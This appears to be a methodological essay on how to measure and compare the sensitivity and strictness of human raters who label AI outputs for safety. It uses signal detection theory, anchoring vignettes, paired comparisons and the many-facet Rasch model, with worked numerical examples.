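At a score of 3, precision is 0.40. The highest precision so far was 0.10 after score 0, 0.20 after score 1 and 0.50 after score 2. Subtracting each of these from 0.40 gives 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to a *Y* of 0.4. The −0.1 is a penalty, because items scored 3 are unsafe less often than items scored 2. The *Y* column adds up to 3.1, which gives an MPA of 0.52. The last column adds up to a WRA of 0.69.

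A rater with high WRA and high MPA separates unsafe from safe items and uses the steps of the scale in a meaningful order. A rater with high WRA but low MPA separates the two groups well overall, but some steps add little, as when a 3 indicates no more danger than a 2. With high MPA and low WRA, higher scores go with more danger, but many safe and unsafe items share a score. Low values on both mean the ratings match the reference poorly. The rater may perceive harm differently, but Mishra and colleagues also list a misunderstood scale and a noisy reference as possible reasons.

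### How the results changed with the reference

The first dataset comes from *Whose View of Safety?* and contains 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The paper's main analysis covers 637 crowd raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of five ethnicities, three age bands and two genders. Five trained raters also judged each image.

The Latinx and East-Asian groups had the lowest MPA when measured against the trained raters, while their WRA was similar to that of other groups. When measured against the rest of the crowd, the Black groups had the lowest MPA and WRA. Permutation tests, which check how often random relabelling would produce such a result, gave *p* < 0.05 for both findings.

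Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harm that historically marginalised groups perceive but the crowd as a whole may miss. Group D above would be in this situation. Some evidence supports them. In *Whose View of Safety?*, agreement among Black raters was 0.26, about as high as in other ethnic groups, while their agreement with everyone else was 0.23. Carelessness would have lowered both figures. The pool also had roughly equal numbers from each ethnicity, so Black raters were no more outnumbered than White raters.

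The results for images tagged as biased give this explanation less support. Mishra and colleagues report that Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive to the guideline reference on these images. For Black raters, this finding is based on a combined score (the harmonic mean of MPA and WRA) of 0.296, compared with 0.294 for White raters. Black raters had the highest MPA of the five ethnic groups, at 0.21, but also the lowest WRA, at 0.48. The dataset's creators also did not collect the trained raters' demographics, so it's unclear whose perspective those raters brought to the task.

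The guideline reference was noisy too. The dataset's creators favoured images on which the earlier judgments were split, and the trained raters, by majority vote, called only 24% of the final set unsafe. As a rough estimate from the published counts, the best possible result is an MPA of about 0.74 and a WRA of about 0.84, which a crowd rater would get by knowing how many of the five trained raters had flagged each image and scoring it accordingly. Values well below 1 therefore don't indicate poor rating.

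The crowd's judgment can also be treated as correct. When *Whose View of Safety?* did this, using the crowd's most common score, the trained raters missed many cases of bias. The same disagreement can therefore count as low sensitivity in either group, depending on whose judgment is treated as correct.

The second dataset was the 107,620 online comments that Kumar and colleagues collected. Mishra and colleagues grouped its raters by the importance of religion to them, sexuality and age, and scored them against the rest of the crowd. Groups for whom religion was important had lower MPA, as did LGBTQ+ groups. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, perhaps because they know the slang and styles of attack on the websites the comments came from. But in the original study, religious and LGBTQ+ raters were also more likely to call comments toxic, so they may have had lower thresholds.

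### Sensitivity or use of the scale?

Mishra and colleagues argue that standard measures, such as the area under the ROC curve, miss part of what an ordinal rating conveys. They tested this by simulating 30 raters who scored 1,000 items. In one condition, raters gave 0 to everything except the most severe items, and gave those a random score above 0. Compared with normal scoring, the standard measures barely changed, but MPA fell sharply. This is an advantage of MPA, since anyone who trained a model on those ratings would want to know that a 4 indicated no more severity than a 1.

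WRA adds much less, since it equals the area under the ROC curve minus half the probability of a tie. The two were closely correlated in both datasets, as this relationship would suggest. In the worked example, the ROC area is 0.77 and the WRA is 0.69. Raters can do well on either measure while using only the ends of the scale, which Mishra and colleagues raise as an objection to the ROC area. For example, a rater who gives every unsafe item a 4 and every safe item a 0 has a perfect WRA of 1.

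That rater makes no errors but has an MPA of only 0.17. Even among perfect raters who use all five scores, MPA depends on where they divide safe from unsafe. It is 1 if they divide between scores 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3, but 0.67 if they divide between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4. MPA therefore mixes sensitivity with how raters use the scale, including how strict they are.

WRA has a similar problem because it gives no credit for ties. For example, suppose two raters have the same *d′* of 1.37 and rate a set in which half the items are unsafe. One has four cutoffs, half a standard deviation apart and centred between the two bell curves. The other is stricter, with every cutoff one standard deviation lower.

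| | MPA | WRA | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred cutoffs | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Stricter rater | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The stricter rater gives so many 4s that unsafe and safe items often tie. WRA falls by 0.13, although the rater is just as good at telling the items apart. A rater who was lenient by the same amount would get the same lower values. For comparison, the largest gap in WRA between ethnic groups on biased images was 0.06.

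The low MPA of the Latinx and East-Asian groups could thus come from scale use, but it could also come from differences within the groups. Each person rated only about 50 images, so a group's score for an image was usually one person's answer, and its 1,000 scores mixed about 21 people's ways of using the scale. If one member's 1 means the same as another's 3, the steps of the group's scale lose their order even when every member is consistent. Mishra and colleagues recommend checking how each group distributes its scores, which would help with differences in scale use between groups but not with differences within them.

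MPA also depends on how common unsafe items are. If the example had three times as many safe items, distributed over the scores in the same proportions, MPA would fall from 0.52 to 0.38 and WRA would stay at 0.69. This may partly explain the finding that crowd raters respond less to the severity of bias than to that of sexual content. White raters' MPA was 0.21 for bias and 0.45 for sexual content, but the trained raters probably called far fewer of the bias images unsafe, which would lower MPA for bias. White raters' WRA was also lower for bias, at 0.51 compared with 0.64 for sexual content, so the number of unsafe images is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

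Graded response models, which estimate each rater's cutoffs separately from how well the rater tells more harmful items from less harmful ones, seem better suited to this problem. Mishra and colleagues object that these models put everyone on one scale of harm and treat a group's different perception as error. This objection is fair if groups rank items differently, but it also applies to their crowd reference, which compares every group with a single set of labels and so gives low scores to a group that ranks items differently. Their own model also assumes that true severity influences every rater's judgment in the same direction. Read strictly, this means that all raters rank items in the same order, in which case low scores could reflect only noise or scale use, and not the differences in perception that the paper infers from them.

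### When experts disagree

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested whether experts provide a stable reference. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy and clarity about the model's limits. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes discussing and practising with the rubric.

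Agreement was poor, which usually means an intraclass correlation below 0.40. This correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors. Disagreement was greatest for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where ratings differed from their average by about 0.60 points, and smallest for replies about ADHD, where they differed by about 0.46.

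The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, the factor that covers the model's limits. Rater A's average was 3.82 and Rater C's was 2.13, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. Interviews showed that C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, partly because a model can't know a user's circumstances. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are defensible, but averaging the two raters' scores gives a result that represents neither standard.

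The interviews are better evidence of principled disagreement than the statistics. The version of the intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used treats a constant gap between raters as disagreement, so a difference in strictness alone can lower it. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 (0 is chance agreement) for boundaries, and take it to mean that when one rater scored high, others scored low. But alpha is also negative when one rater nearly always gives 4 and another nearly always gives 2. Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that rater A scored 4, barely more than the 92% of all replies to which C gave a 2.

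Jafari and colleagues describe Rater C as seeing the most harm, because C had the highest average score for severity of harm, 4.73. But in their published rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C saw the *least* harm while being strictest about boundaries, and it would be wrong to call C a generally strict expert.

Experts can agree more closely when the task is narrower. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who used a more restricted rubric to rate the safety of simulated chatbot conversations. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists sorted posts into four levels of suicide risk with weighted kappas between 0.94 and 0.96, though on only 20 posts. So the disagreement in Jafari and colleagues' study is not inevitable. But a rubric can produce agreement by settling a contested question in advance. A panel can also agree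 and still be wrong, as *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) points out.

### Reporting results under more than one reference

A sensible rule is to score every group on the same items against at least two references from different people, such as guideline labels and the crowd without that group. An analyst should call one group more sensitive than another only if it scores higher against each reference. Otherwise the claim should name the reference, for example "Black raters' scores matched the rest of the crowd less closely than other groups' scores did". If several experts supply the labels, each should also serve as a separate reference, because averaging their labels would hide a disagreement like the one between Raters A and C.

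For each reference, the analyst should report the share of items labelled unsafe under it and how well its labellers agree. The analyst should also report each group's threshold and internal agreement alongside its sensitivity. A result that holds under two references may still reflect a blind spot they share.

Where the references give opposite answers, the next step is to read the items that cause the conflict. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons for disagreement about safety labels: raters misunderstand or mishandle the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. Better quality control can fix the mistakes and clearer wording can fix the ambiguity, but when people hold different values, someone has to decide whose view the labels should represent.

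## Telling a different standard from a different perception

One group can flag more than another because it has a lower threshold or because it sees more harm in everything. In the first invented example, both explanations fitted Group B's flags exactly. Under the usual model of a yes/no judgment, the two explanations always fit equally well, however many ratings there are, so an analyst needs another kind of data to tell them apart.

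### Why more ratings do not help

Let *θ* be an item's latent harm. A rater perceives an amount of harm

*x* = *aθ* + *b* + noise,

where *a* is how steeply perceived harm rises with latent harm, *b* is extra harm that the rater sees in every item, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The rater flags the item if *x* exceeds a threshold *k*. This happens when the noise is greater than *k* − *aθ* − *b*, so

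P(flag) = Φ(*aθ* + *b* − *k*).

Here *b* and *k* appear only as the difference *b* − *k*, so adding the same number to both leaves every probability unchanged. Ratings can therefore reveal *a* and *b* − *k*, but not *b* or *k* separately.

If harmless items are at *θ* = −½ and harmful items are at *θ* = ½, then *a* is the *d′* of signal detection analysis and *k* − *b* is its *c*. So the measured threshold, *c*, is the rater's own threshold, *k*, minus their perceptual shift, *b*. In the table, *a* is 1.1 for everyone, and three different versions of Group B produce the same flags.

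| | *b* | *k* | *c* | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 60% | 20% |
| Group B has a lower threshold | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 76% | 34% |
| Group B sees more harm | 0.44 | 0.29 | −0.15 | 76% | 34% |
| Group B sees much more harm and has a higher threshold | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 76% | 34% |

In the last row, Group B has to perceive more harm than Group A before it flags anything, even though its measured threshold is lower. Differences in perception and standard can also cancel out. If Group B saw much more harm and raised its threshold by the same amount, its flags would match Group A's and the analyst would find no gap.

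An ordinal scale helps only a little, because a uniform perceptual shift looks the same as lowering every cutoff between scores by the same amount. But the distances between cutoffs are measurable. If Group B gives the top score more readily than Group A but separates "not harmful" from "slightly harmful" at the same point, a uniform perceptual shift can't be the whole explanation. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) describes the same limit in surveys where people rate their own health. A researcher can't use those ratings alone to estimate both how health differs between groups and how the groups' cutoffs differ.

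### An illusion that changes *c*

*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) shows why it is a mistake to take a change in *d′* as a sign of altered perception and a change in *c* as a sign of an altered decision, as researchers often do. The study used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards.

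In one simulation, ten observers each judged 1,000 lines as "long" or "short". The lines were 5 or 7 cm long, and tails on their ends created an illusion that changed their apparent length by 13% in either direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm affected every impression. The observers always answered "long" if the line looked longer than 6 cm. The illusion therefore changed only what they saw, yet it changed *c* and left *d′* unchanged. A second simulation, in which the tails changed the observers' threshold instead of their perception, gave similar values.

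In Witt and colleagues' diagrams, the illusion changes the perceived length of both lines by 0.8 cm. The difference between them stays at 2 cm, so the expected *d′* is 2/1.2 = 1.67 for both kinds of tail, while the expected *c* is −0.67 with outward tails and 0.67 with inward ones. *d′* stays the same only because both lines shift equally. If each line changed by 13% of its own length, the long line would shift by 0.91 cm and the short one by 0.65 cm, and *d′* would be 1.88 with outward tails and 1.45 with inward ones. Likewise, a perceptual shift in safety ratings leaves *d′* unchanged only if it adds as much perceived harm to harmless items as to harmful ones.

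Witt and colleagues describe an exception for experiments in which the signal is either present or completely absent. A perceptual bias then affects only the signal, so they conclude that it will appear in *d′* and that *c* will reflect only decisions. Under the usual definition, however, *c* also changes, because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two bell curves. If only unsafe items gain 0.8 standard deviations of perceived harm, *d′* rises by 0.8 and *c* falls by 0.4, while the false-alarm rate stays the same. The exception would rarely apply to safety ratings anyway, because even a harmless conversation has content in which people can see harm.

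Anyone who reproduces the simulation using the preprint's formula for *c*, *z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*), will get values that are doubled and have the wrong sign, because the formula omits the factor of −½. An erratum followed in 2016, and Colorado State University's *Demos and Code* lists code for it. The argument follows from the equation for P(flag) and does not depend on the simulation.

A difference in *c* between two groups of annotators is therefore not enough to show that their standards differ, and equal values of *d′* don't show that they perceive the same amount of harm. Witt and colleagues describe several published studies that overlooked this. In one from 2012, people watched two objects move towards each other and were more likely to report a bounce if they heard a sound at the moment of contact. The sound changed *c* but not *d′*, and the researchers concluded that it affected decisions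 and found no perceptual effect. Their data were equally consistent with a real change in what people saw. Jakob and colleagues avoided this mistake in their fifth study of bias detection by collecting a different judgment to find out where a shift in *c* came from.

### Adding a second measure

For line lengths, a second measure can separate a different standard from a different perception. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) showed people a line. On some trials people judged whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line, and on others they adjusted a line on the screen to match the length they had seen. They didn't know which task was coming until the line had disappeared. The researchers tried to bias these judgments in three ways. Some people saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, some lost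 more points for one kind of mistake than for the other, and some saw one kind of line more often.

All three manipulations shifted *c*, with effects of 0.67 standard deviations for the illusion, 0.79 for the unequal frequencies and 1.08 for the unequal penalties. Only the illusion changed the lengths that people reproduced, with an effect of 1.29, compared with 0.15 for frequencies and −0.12 for penalties. For the last two, the evidence was about four to one in favour of no effect. The penalties had the largest effect on decisions, so weakness is unlikely to explain why they did not change the reproduced lengths.

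Annotators can't draw the amount of harm they see, and the more convenient alternatives seem less reliable. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues also modelled reaction times. The patterns differed between the illusion and the other manipulations, but not distinctly enough to identify a perceptual effect on their own. Asking people how sure they are has a similar weakness. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025), the same researchers penalised mistakes in one direction five times as heavily as mistakes in the other. Across two experiments with 204 people, these penalties affected confidence as well as decisions. An annotator who fears missing something harmful may therefore become more confident in their flags without seeing any more harm.

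The line experiment worked because the line that people adjusted gave them a fair standard of comparison. If it had carried the same tails as the original, the illusion would have affected both lines and cancelled out. Any method for separating *b* from *k* in harm ratings also needs a standard that both groups perceive alike. A group that saw more harm in everything, including the standard, would look like a group with a lower threshold.

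### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented cases that everyone rates on the same scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed the method for surveys in which people from different countries use the same words differently. Respondents say how much influence they have over their government, then answer the same question about several fictional people. One lacks clean drinking water and supports an opposition candidate who is about to win. Another can't vote and "suffers in silence".

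The fictional people are the same for everyone, so differences in how respondents rate them should come from how they use the scale. King and colleagues' simplest correction replaces each person's answer about themselves with its position among their answers about the vignettes. The same could be done with harm scores. Suppose one annotator scores a conversation 3 and three increasingly harmful vignettes 1, 2 and 4, while another scores the conversation 4 and the vignettes 2, 4 and 5. The second annotator gave the conversation a higher score but placed it level with the middle vignette, while the first placed it above that vignette.

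The correction can reverse a result. In surveys of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Mexican respondents reported having less say in government than the Chinese did, although Mexican voters had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. After the correction, the Mexican respondents had more say. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of the person who suffers in silence.

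The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being studied, so *k* in the notation above is the same for both. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error, so the group difference in *b* is zero for the vignettes.

A vignette for safety annotation should spell out the harm, so that raters have little to infer. It might describe a chatbot that told a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and say that the user then spent a night in hospital. Suppose 50% of Group A and 58% of Group B would flag the chatbot's reply. The corresponding *z* values are 0 and 0.20, so Group B's threshold is lower by 0.20. The groups' values of *c* on the ordinary conversations differ by 0.44, so the remaining 0.24 is a perceptual shift. The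 threshold difference would explain the whole gap if Group B had flagged the vignette 67% of the time, and none of it if the rate had been 50%.

These figures would be very uncertain in practice. With 100 raters in each group and only one vignette, a 95% interval on the difference in thresholds runs from about −0.15 to 0.55, which includes both extremes. The subtraction also assumes the vignette is as hard to judge as the conversations. If its clear wording halves the noise, a gap of 0.20 on the vignette corresponds to a difference of only 0.10 on the conversations. A real study would need several vignettes at different levels of harm and a model that estimates their noise.

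A violation of vignette equivalence is more serious because more data does not fix it. Suppose Group B has the same threshold as Group A but sees 0.44 more harm in everything, perhaps because more of its members know someone hurt by bad medical advice. Group B will then flag the vignette 67% of the time, and the analyst will attribute the entire gap to a lower threshold. Response consistency could also fail, for example if raters are more cautious with real chatbot output than with an invented story.

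Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on older people in England, using ratings of memory and concentration from 1,782 people and ratings of mobility from 1,280. Their test of vignette equivalence checks whether all groups see the same *difference* between any two vignettes. Vignette equivalence failed for both topics, even though more than 93% of respondents ranked the vignettes consistently with the intended order. The test can't detect a group that sees every vignette as worse by the same amount, because that shift would again look like a change in cutoffs.

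One study tested response consistency by comparing the cutoffs people used for the vignettes with cutoffs inferred from more objective information, such as memory tests and walking speed. The cutoffs did not match for either topic, memory and concentration or mobility. A weaker test, which needs fewer assumptions, found a mismatch only for mobility. Correcting the self-ratings with vignettes also made them slightly less accurate, lowering their correlation with the objective measures from 0.508 to 0.459 for memory and concentration, and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility.

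These results are discouraging, but they aren't a reason to abandon vignettes. Bago d'Uva and colleagues mention a study of drinking in which the correction did help, perhaps because drinking is a narrower concept. Vignettes might therefore work better for one specific safety criterion, such as dangerous medical advice, than for harm in general. They may also be more reliable within one country than across several. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions in eight countries in Africa and Asia. Both failed in comparisons between countries, but vignette equivalence held within some of them. Safety researchers would find such checks harder to run, because harm has no equivalent of a walking-speed test.

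### Changing the instructions or the cost of errors

An experimenter can also try to move the threshold directly, for example by telling raters that a missed harmful reply is five times as bad as a false alarm. The line experiments suggest that such penalties change decisions without changing perception. It is an open question whether this holds for racist jokes or medical advice, where a warning about missed harm might make people look harder and notice more.

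Changing the penalties for errors does not by itself show why two groups differ. If the new penalties lower *c* by the same amount in both groups, the original gap remains, and its cause is still unclear. If the penalties come with feedback, the gap may close even though the groups still perceive harm differently. A group that sees more harm will learn that it is making too many false alarms and will raise its threshold to compensate.

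Giving all raters the same rule can help distinguish a different standard from a different perception, but only if the groups still disagree. Suppose raters must flag any reply that recommends a dose of a medicine, and two groups still flag different replies. Different personal thresholds for harm can't easily explain this, so the groups probably read the replies, or the rule, differently. If the groups now flag the same replies, the rule may have replaced their personal thresholds, or it may have directed their attention away from a harm that only one group had noticed.

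A better experiment would randomly assign members of each group to different instructions and have everyone rate both vignettes and ordinary items. If stricter instructions changed the ratings of both by the same amount, that would support the idea that they moved only the threshold. A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiments that varied guidelines or the consequences of errors for human safety raters and compared groups in this way, though some may exist.

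### Comparing items in pairs

Asking which of two items is more harmful seems to avoid the threshold altogether, because the rater doesn't have to decide whether either one is harmful enough to flag. If *b<sub>i</sub>* is the extra harm that a group sees in item *i*, the probability of choosing item *i* over item *j* is

Φ([*a*(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *θ<sub>j</sub>*) + *b<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*]/√2).

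Paired comparisons remove the threshold *k*, but they also remove any perceptual shift that applies equally to all content, because *b<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* are equal and cancel. They therefore can't distinguish a lower threshold from a tendency to see more harm in everything, but they can reveal a shift that affects only some kinds of content. For example, if a group sees an extra 0.5 of harm in racial insults, it will choose a racial insult over an equally harmful insult of another kind 64% of the time, instead of 50%.

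If two groups flag items at different rates but make the same choices in paired comparisons, the gap must come from something that affects all the items about equally, either the threshold or a general shift. This is useful to know for reward models, which developers often train on such comparisons.

Even a choice between two items can reflect a habit of answering. *Susceptibility to Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions in autistic children* raises this problem with studies that ask children which of two circles is bigger. A child may see a difference or may favour one answer when unsure, so autistic and non-autistic children could give different answers without seeing the circles differently. The paper points to a more elaborate forced-choice procedure as a remedy. An annotator might similarly choose a racial insult over another item whenever the two seem equally bad, because it feels like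 the safer answer. Offering "equally harmful" as an option would show how often raters are unsure, although people may differ in how readily they use it.

### Asking about harm and blocking separately

"How harmful is this?" and "Should the system block it?" are different questions, but a single safety label mixes them. A person may find a comment vile and still think it should stay online. *Toxic speech and limited demand for content moderation on social media* treats demand for moderation as separate from toxicity and reports that this demand is limited.

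Asking raters both how harmful a conversation is and whether it should be blocked shows where each group places the line for blocking relative to its own harm scores, because a difference in perception affects both answers and cancels out. Suppose both groups score 40% of conversations 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, but Group A wants 30% blocked and Group B wants 40% blocked. The groups then differ in how much scored harm they tolerate. An analyst can conclude that they differ in how much perceived harm they tolerate only by assuming that a 3 means the same thing to both, which is false if one group reserves high scores for worse content. Raters may also adjust one answer to fit the other if both questions appear on the same screen. Asking the questions in separate sessions, or asking each question to a different random half of each group, would reduce this.

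Gaps can also depend on whose harm the question is about, as *Whose View of Safety?* found for Black and White raters. *Just a strange pic* reports average scores from 0 to 4 for how harmful people themselves found AI-generated images and how harmful they thought others would find them.

| | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White annotators | 0.70 | 1.04 |
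| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

The gap between Black and White annotators was 0.39 points for harm to themselves and 0.19 for harm to others. Between women and men, it was 0.21 and 0.08. The same people rated the same images on the same scale, so if one group had used higher numbers throughout, the gaps should have been similar for both questions. This is some evidence that scale use alone does not explain the gaps. It does not show that perception explains the rest, because answers about other people depend on whom the annotator has in mind, which the study did not record.

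The researchers also tested whether people reacted more strongly to images of their own group. They removed 350 sexual or gender-related images from the comparison of women and men, and 200 images related to race or nationality from the comparison of White and other annotators. The results hardly changed, so they concluded that images of women were not the reason for women's higher harm scores. But they tested the difference between each group's two scores, not the level of either score, so the results support this conclusion less strongly than they suggest.

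### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters can sometimes explain directly whether they saw something different or applied a different standard, as the psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed did.

*Just a strange pic* provides written reasons on a larger scale. Its 637 annotators left 5,372 comments, many of which describe what a person saw in the image. One annotator wrote of red paint, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood." One dismissed a distorted face as a harmless flaw, while another took a distorted face in a different image to be "indicative of pain". Comments like these suggest differences in perception. A comment on an image of emaciated people, "It's more sad than harmful", suggests a different standard, since the annotator noticed the suffering but didn't consider it harmful.

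Some comments fit neither explanation. Annotators were supposed to judge the image, but some judged the text prompt that had produced it, and one wrote that the image "isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is". In 168 comments, annotators expressed confusion about the image or the task.

Annotators also often mentioned emotions, including fear (233 times), sadness (62 times) and disgust by name (13 times). Nearly half of the mentions of fear concerned violent images, but the second-largest share concerned images that the annotator had not considered harmful. An emotional reaction is therefore a poor substitute for a harm rating, since a frightened annotator may still find an image acceptable.

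The comments come from an unrepresentative subset of the ratings. Annotators commented on only 16.8% of the images they rated, and a third of them never commented. Ninety people left more than 20 comments each, and together they wrote at least 35% of the total. *Whose View of Safety?* shows the full annotation form, which required a written answer only from people who said an image was harmful for some "other" reason. People who saw nothing wrong had little cause to write anything, but their reasons are just as important for explaining a gap.

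Sorting thousands of comments by machine adds further error. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the moral concerns in each comment, and they checked it on 5,000 Reddit posts that trained people had already labelled. When the model labelled a post as expressing a concern with care, it was right 75% of the time, but it found only 42% of the posts that did. For purity, a concern related to disgust, it was right 31% of the time and found 20%. The researchers report that comments labelled as being about purity had higher harm scores and more disagreement, but most of those comments may not have been about purity.

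People may also invent a reason after making a judgment. An analyst can reduce some of these problems by requiring a short explanation for a random sample of each person's ratings, including items they did not flag. Coders who don't know the rater's group can then record whether the rater mentions something the other group's explanations leave out, or describes the same harm but disagrees about whether it is serious enough to flag.

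## Estimating strictness without a reference label: the many-facet Rasch model

Signal detection analysis needs reference labels to measure a rater's threshold, and experts and crowds often disagree about those labels. The many-facet Rasch model instead compares raters on the items they have in common, while also estimating how harmful each item is. Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for school tests, and John Linacre extended it in the late 1980s to tests scored by judges.

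### The terms of the model

Suppose raters answer several questions about each comment on ordered scales, with higher answers meaning more harm. If *P<sub>nijk</sub>* is the probability that rater *j* gives comment *n* the answer *k* on question *i*, the model is

ln(*P<sub>nijk</sub>* / *P<sub>nij(k−1)</sub>*) = *θ<sub>n</sub>* − *δ<sub>i</sub>* − *α<sub>j</sub>* − *τ<sub>k</sub>*.

The left side is the log-odds of choosing an answer over the one just below it, in logits. For a yes/no question, 0 logits means a 50% chance of "yes", 1 logit means 73% and −1 logit means 27%. The right side has four terms:

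- *θ<sub>n</sub>* is the comment's latent harm.
- *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the question's difficulty. Many comments are disrespectful but few call for genocide, so a question about genocide has a higher difficulty than one about respect.
- *α<sub>j</sub>* is the rater severity parameter, which acts as the rater's threshold.
- *τ<sub>k</sub>* is the size of the step from answer *k* − 1 to answer *k*.

For example, a question might have the answers "no", "somewhat" and "yes", with steps of −1 and 1. If *θ* − *δ* − *α* is 0.5, the rater answers "no" 12% of the time, "somewhat" 55% and "yes" 33%. A rater whose *α* is 1 logit higher answers "no" 33% of the time, "somewhat" 55% and "yes" 12%. All questions can share the same steps, or each can have its own. Niu, Bradley and colleagues describe the second option, the "partial credit" version, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating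 and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*.

High "severity" means fewer flags because *α* has a minus sign in front of it. Some researchers use the reverse sign. For example, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) gives each rater a Rasch score for the tendency to detect hate speech, and a high score means more flags.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every comment's *θ* and every rater's *α* leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the origin, usually by setting the average *α* and the average *δ* to 0. A rater with an *α* of 0 is average for that pool, not neutral, and would get a higher value in a stricter pool. When Sachdeva and Boudol compare two scales from separate fits, they therefore compare only differences between values on each scale.

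The model also assumes that all raters discriminate equally, meaning their chance of flagging rises equally steeply with harm. Otherwise one rater could be stricter than another on mild comments and less strict on extreme ones, and no single number would describe their difference in strictness. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) chose a Rasch model for hate speech because models with unequal slopes allow this kind of inconsistency.

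If raters differ in sensitivity, the model misestimates some of their thresholds. Suppose a rater has half the usual slope and a true threshold of 0. This rater flags 73% of comments with a *θ* of 2, and from those comments the model estimates the threshold *α* as 1. The rater flags 27% of comments with a *θ* of −2, which gives an estimate of −1. An insensitive rater thus seems to have a high threshold on harmful material and a low one on harmless material. Correcting this requires a model that gives each rater a separate slope.

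### Recovering the order of two comments

Suppose there is a single yes/no question, with its difficulty and step set to 0. Comment X has a *θ* of 0.2 and goes to strict raters with an *α* of −0.8, so *θ* − *α* is 1 logit and 73% of them flag it. Comment Y is more harmful, with a *θ* of 0.8, but it goes to lenient raters with an *α* of 0.8, so *θ* − *α* is 0 and 50% flag it. Ranking the comments by flag rate would wrongly place X as the more harmful one.

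To correct for the raters' strictness, the analyst converts each rate back to logits and adds the raters' *α*. Comment X gets 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and comment Y gets 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, which restores the correct order. The table shows how often each set of raters would have flagged both comments.

| | *θ* | Flagged by strict raters (*α* = −0.8) | Flagged by lenient raters (*α* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment X | 0.2 | 73% | 35% |
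| Comment Y | 0.8 | 83% | 50% |

The correction requires the values of *α*, which nobody knows in advance. They come from comments that both kinds of rater have judged. Take one strict rater, S, and one lenient rater, L, and look only at the comments that exactly one of them flagged. The odds that S was the one who flagged a comment are

exp(*θ* − *α<sub>S</sub>*) / exp(*θ* − *α<sub>L</sub>*) = exp(*α<sub>L</sub>* − *α<sub>S</sub>*).

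The comment's harm cancels out. In the example, the odds are e<sup>1.6</sup>, or about 5 to 1. If S flagged 83 of 100 disputed comments, an analyst could estimate the gap in thresholds as ln(83/17) = 1.6 logits without deciding whether any of the comments was harmful. A logit is about 0.6 of the standard deviations used for *c*, so the gap is almost 1 on the signal detection scale.

This also gives a simple check on the assumption of equal discrimination. If the odds are 5 to 1 among mild comments, they should be about 5 to 1 among extreme comments too.

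### Linking raters through shared items

Before fitting the model, the analyst should check that shared comments connect all the raters. The connection can be indirect. If raters 1 and 2 both rated some of the same comments, and raters 2 and 3 both rated some others, the model can compare all three.

If two groups rate no comments in common, there are no disputed comments to count. Suppose the strict raters saw only comments like X and the lenient raters saw only comments like Y. Every row below then gives the same predicted flag rates, 73% for X and 50% for Y.

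| Gap in thresholds | *α*, first group | *α*, second group | *θ* of X | *θ* of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.6 logits | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 logits | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

An analyst can't tell from the ratings which row is true, or even which comment is more harmful, and more ratings of the same kind would not help. Setting the average *α* of each group to 0 still produces estimates, but it assumes that the groups have equal thresholds, when the analyst wanted to find out whether they do.

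Several ratings per item do not guarantee a link between groups of raters. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) mentions three to five raters per item as typical but adds that raters must also overlap across items. If three members of one group rate each of that group's comments, and nobody else sees them, the group is still not linked to the others.

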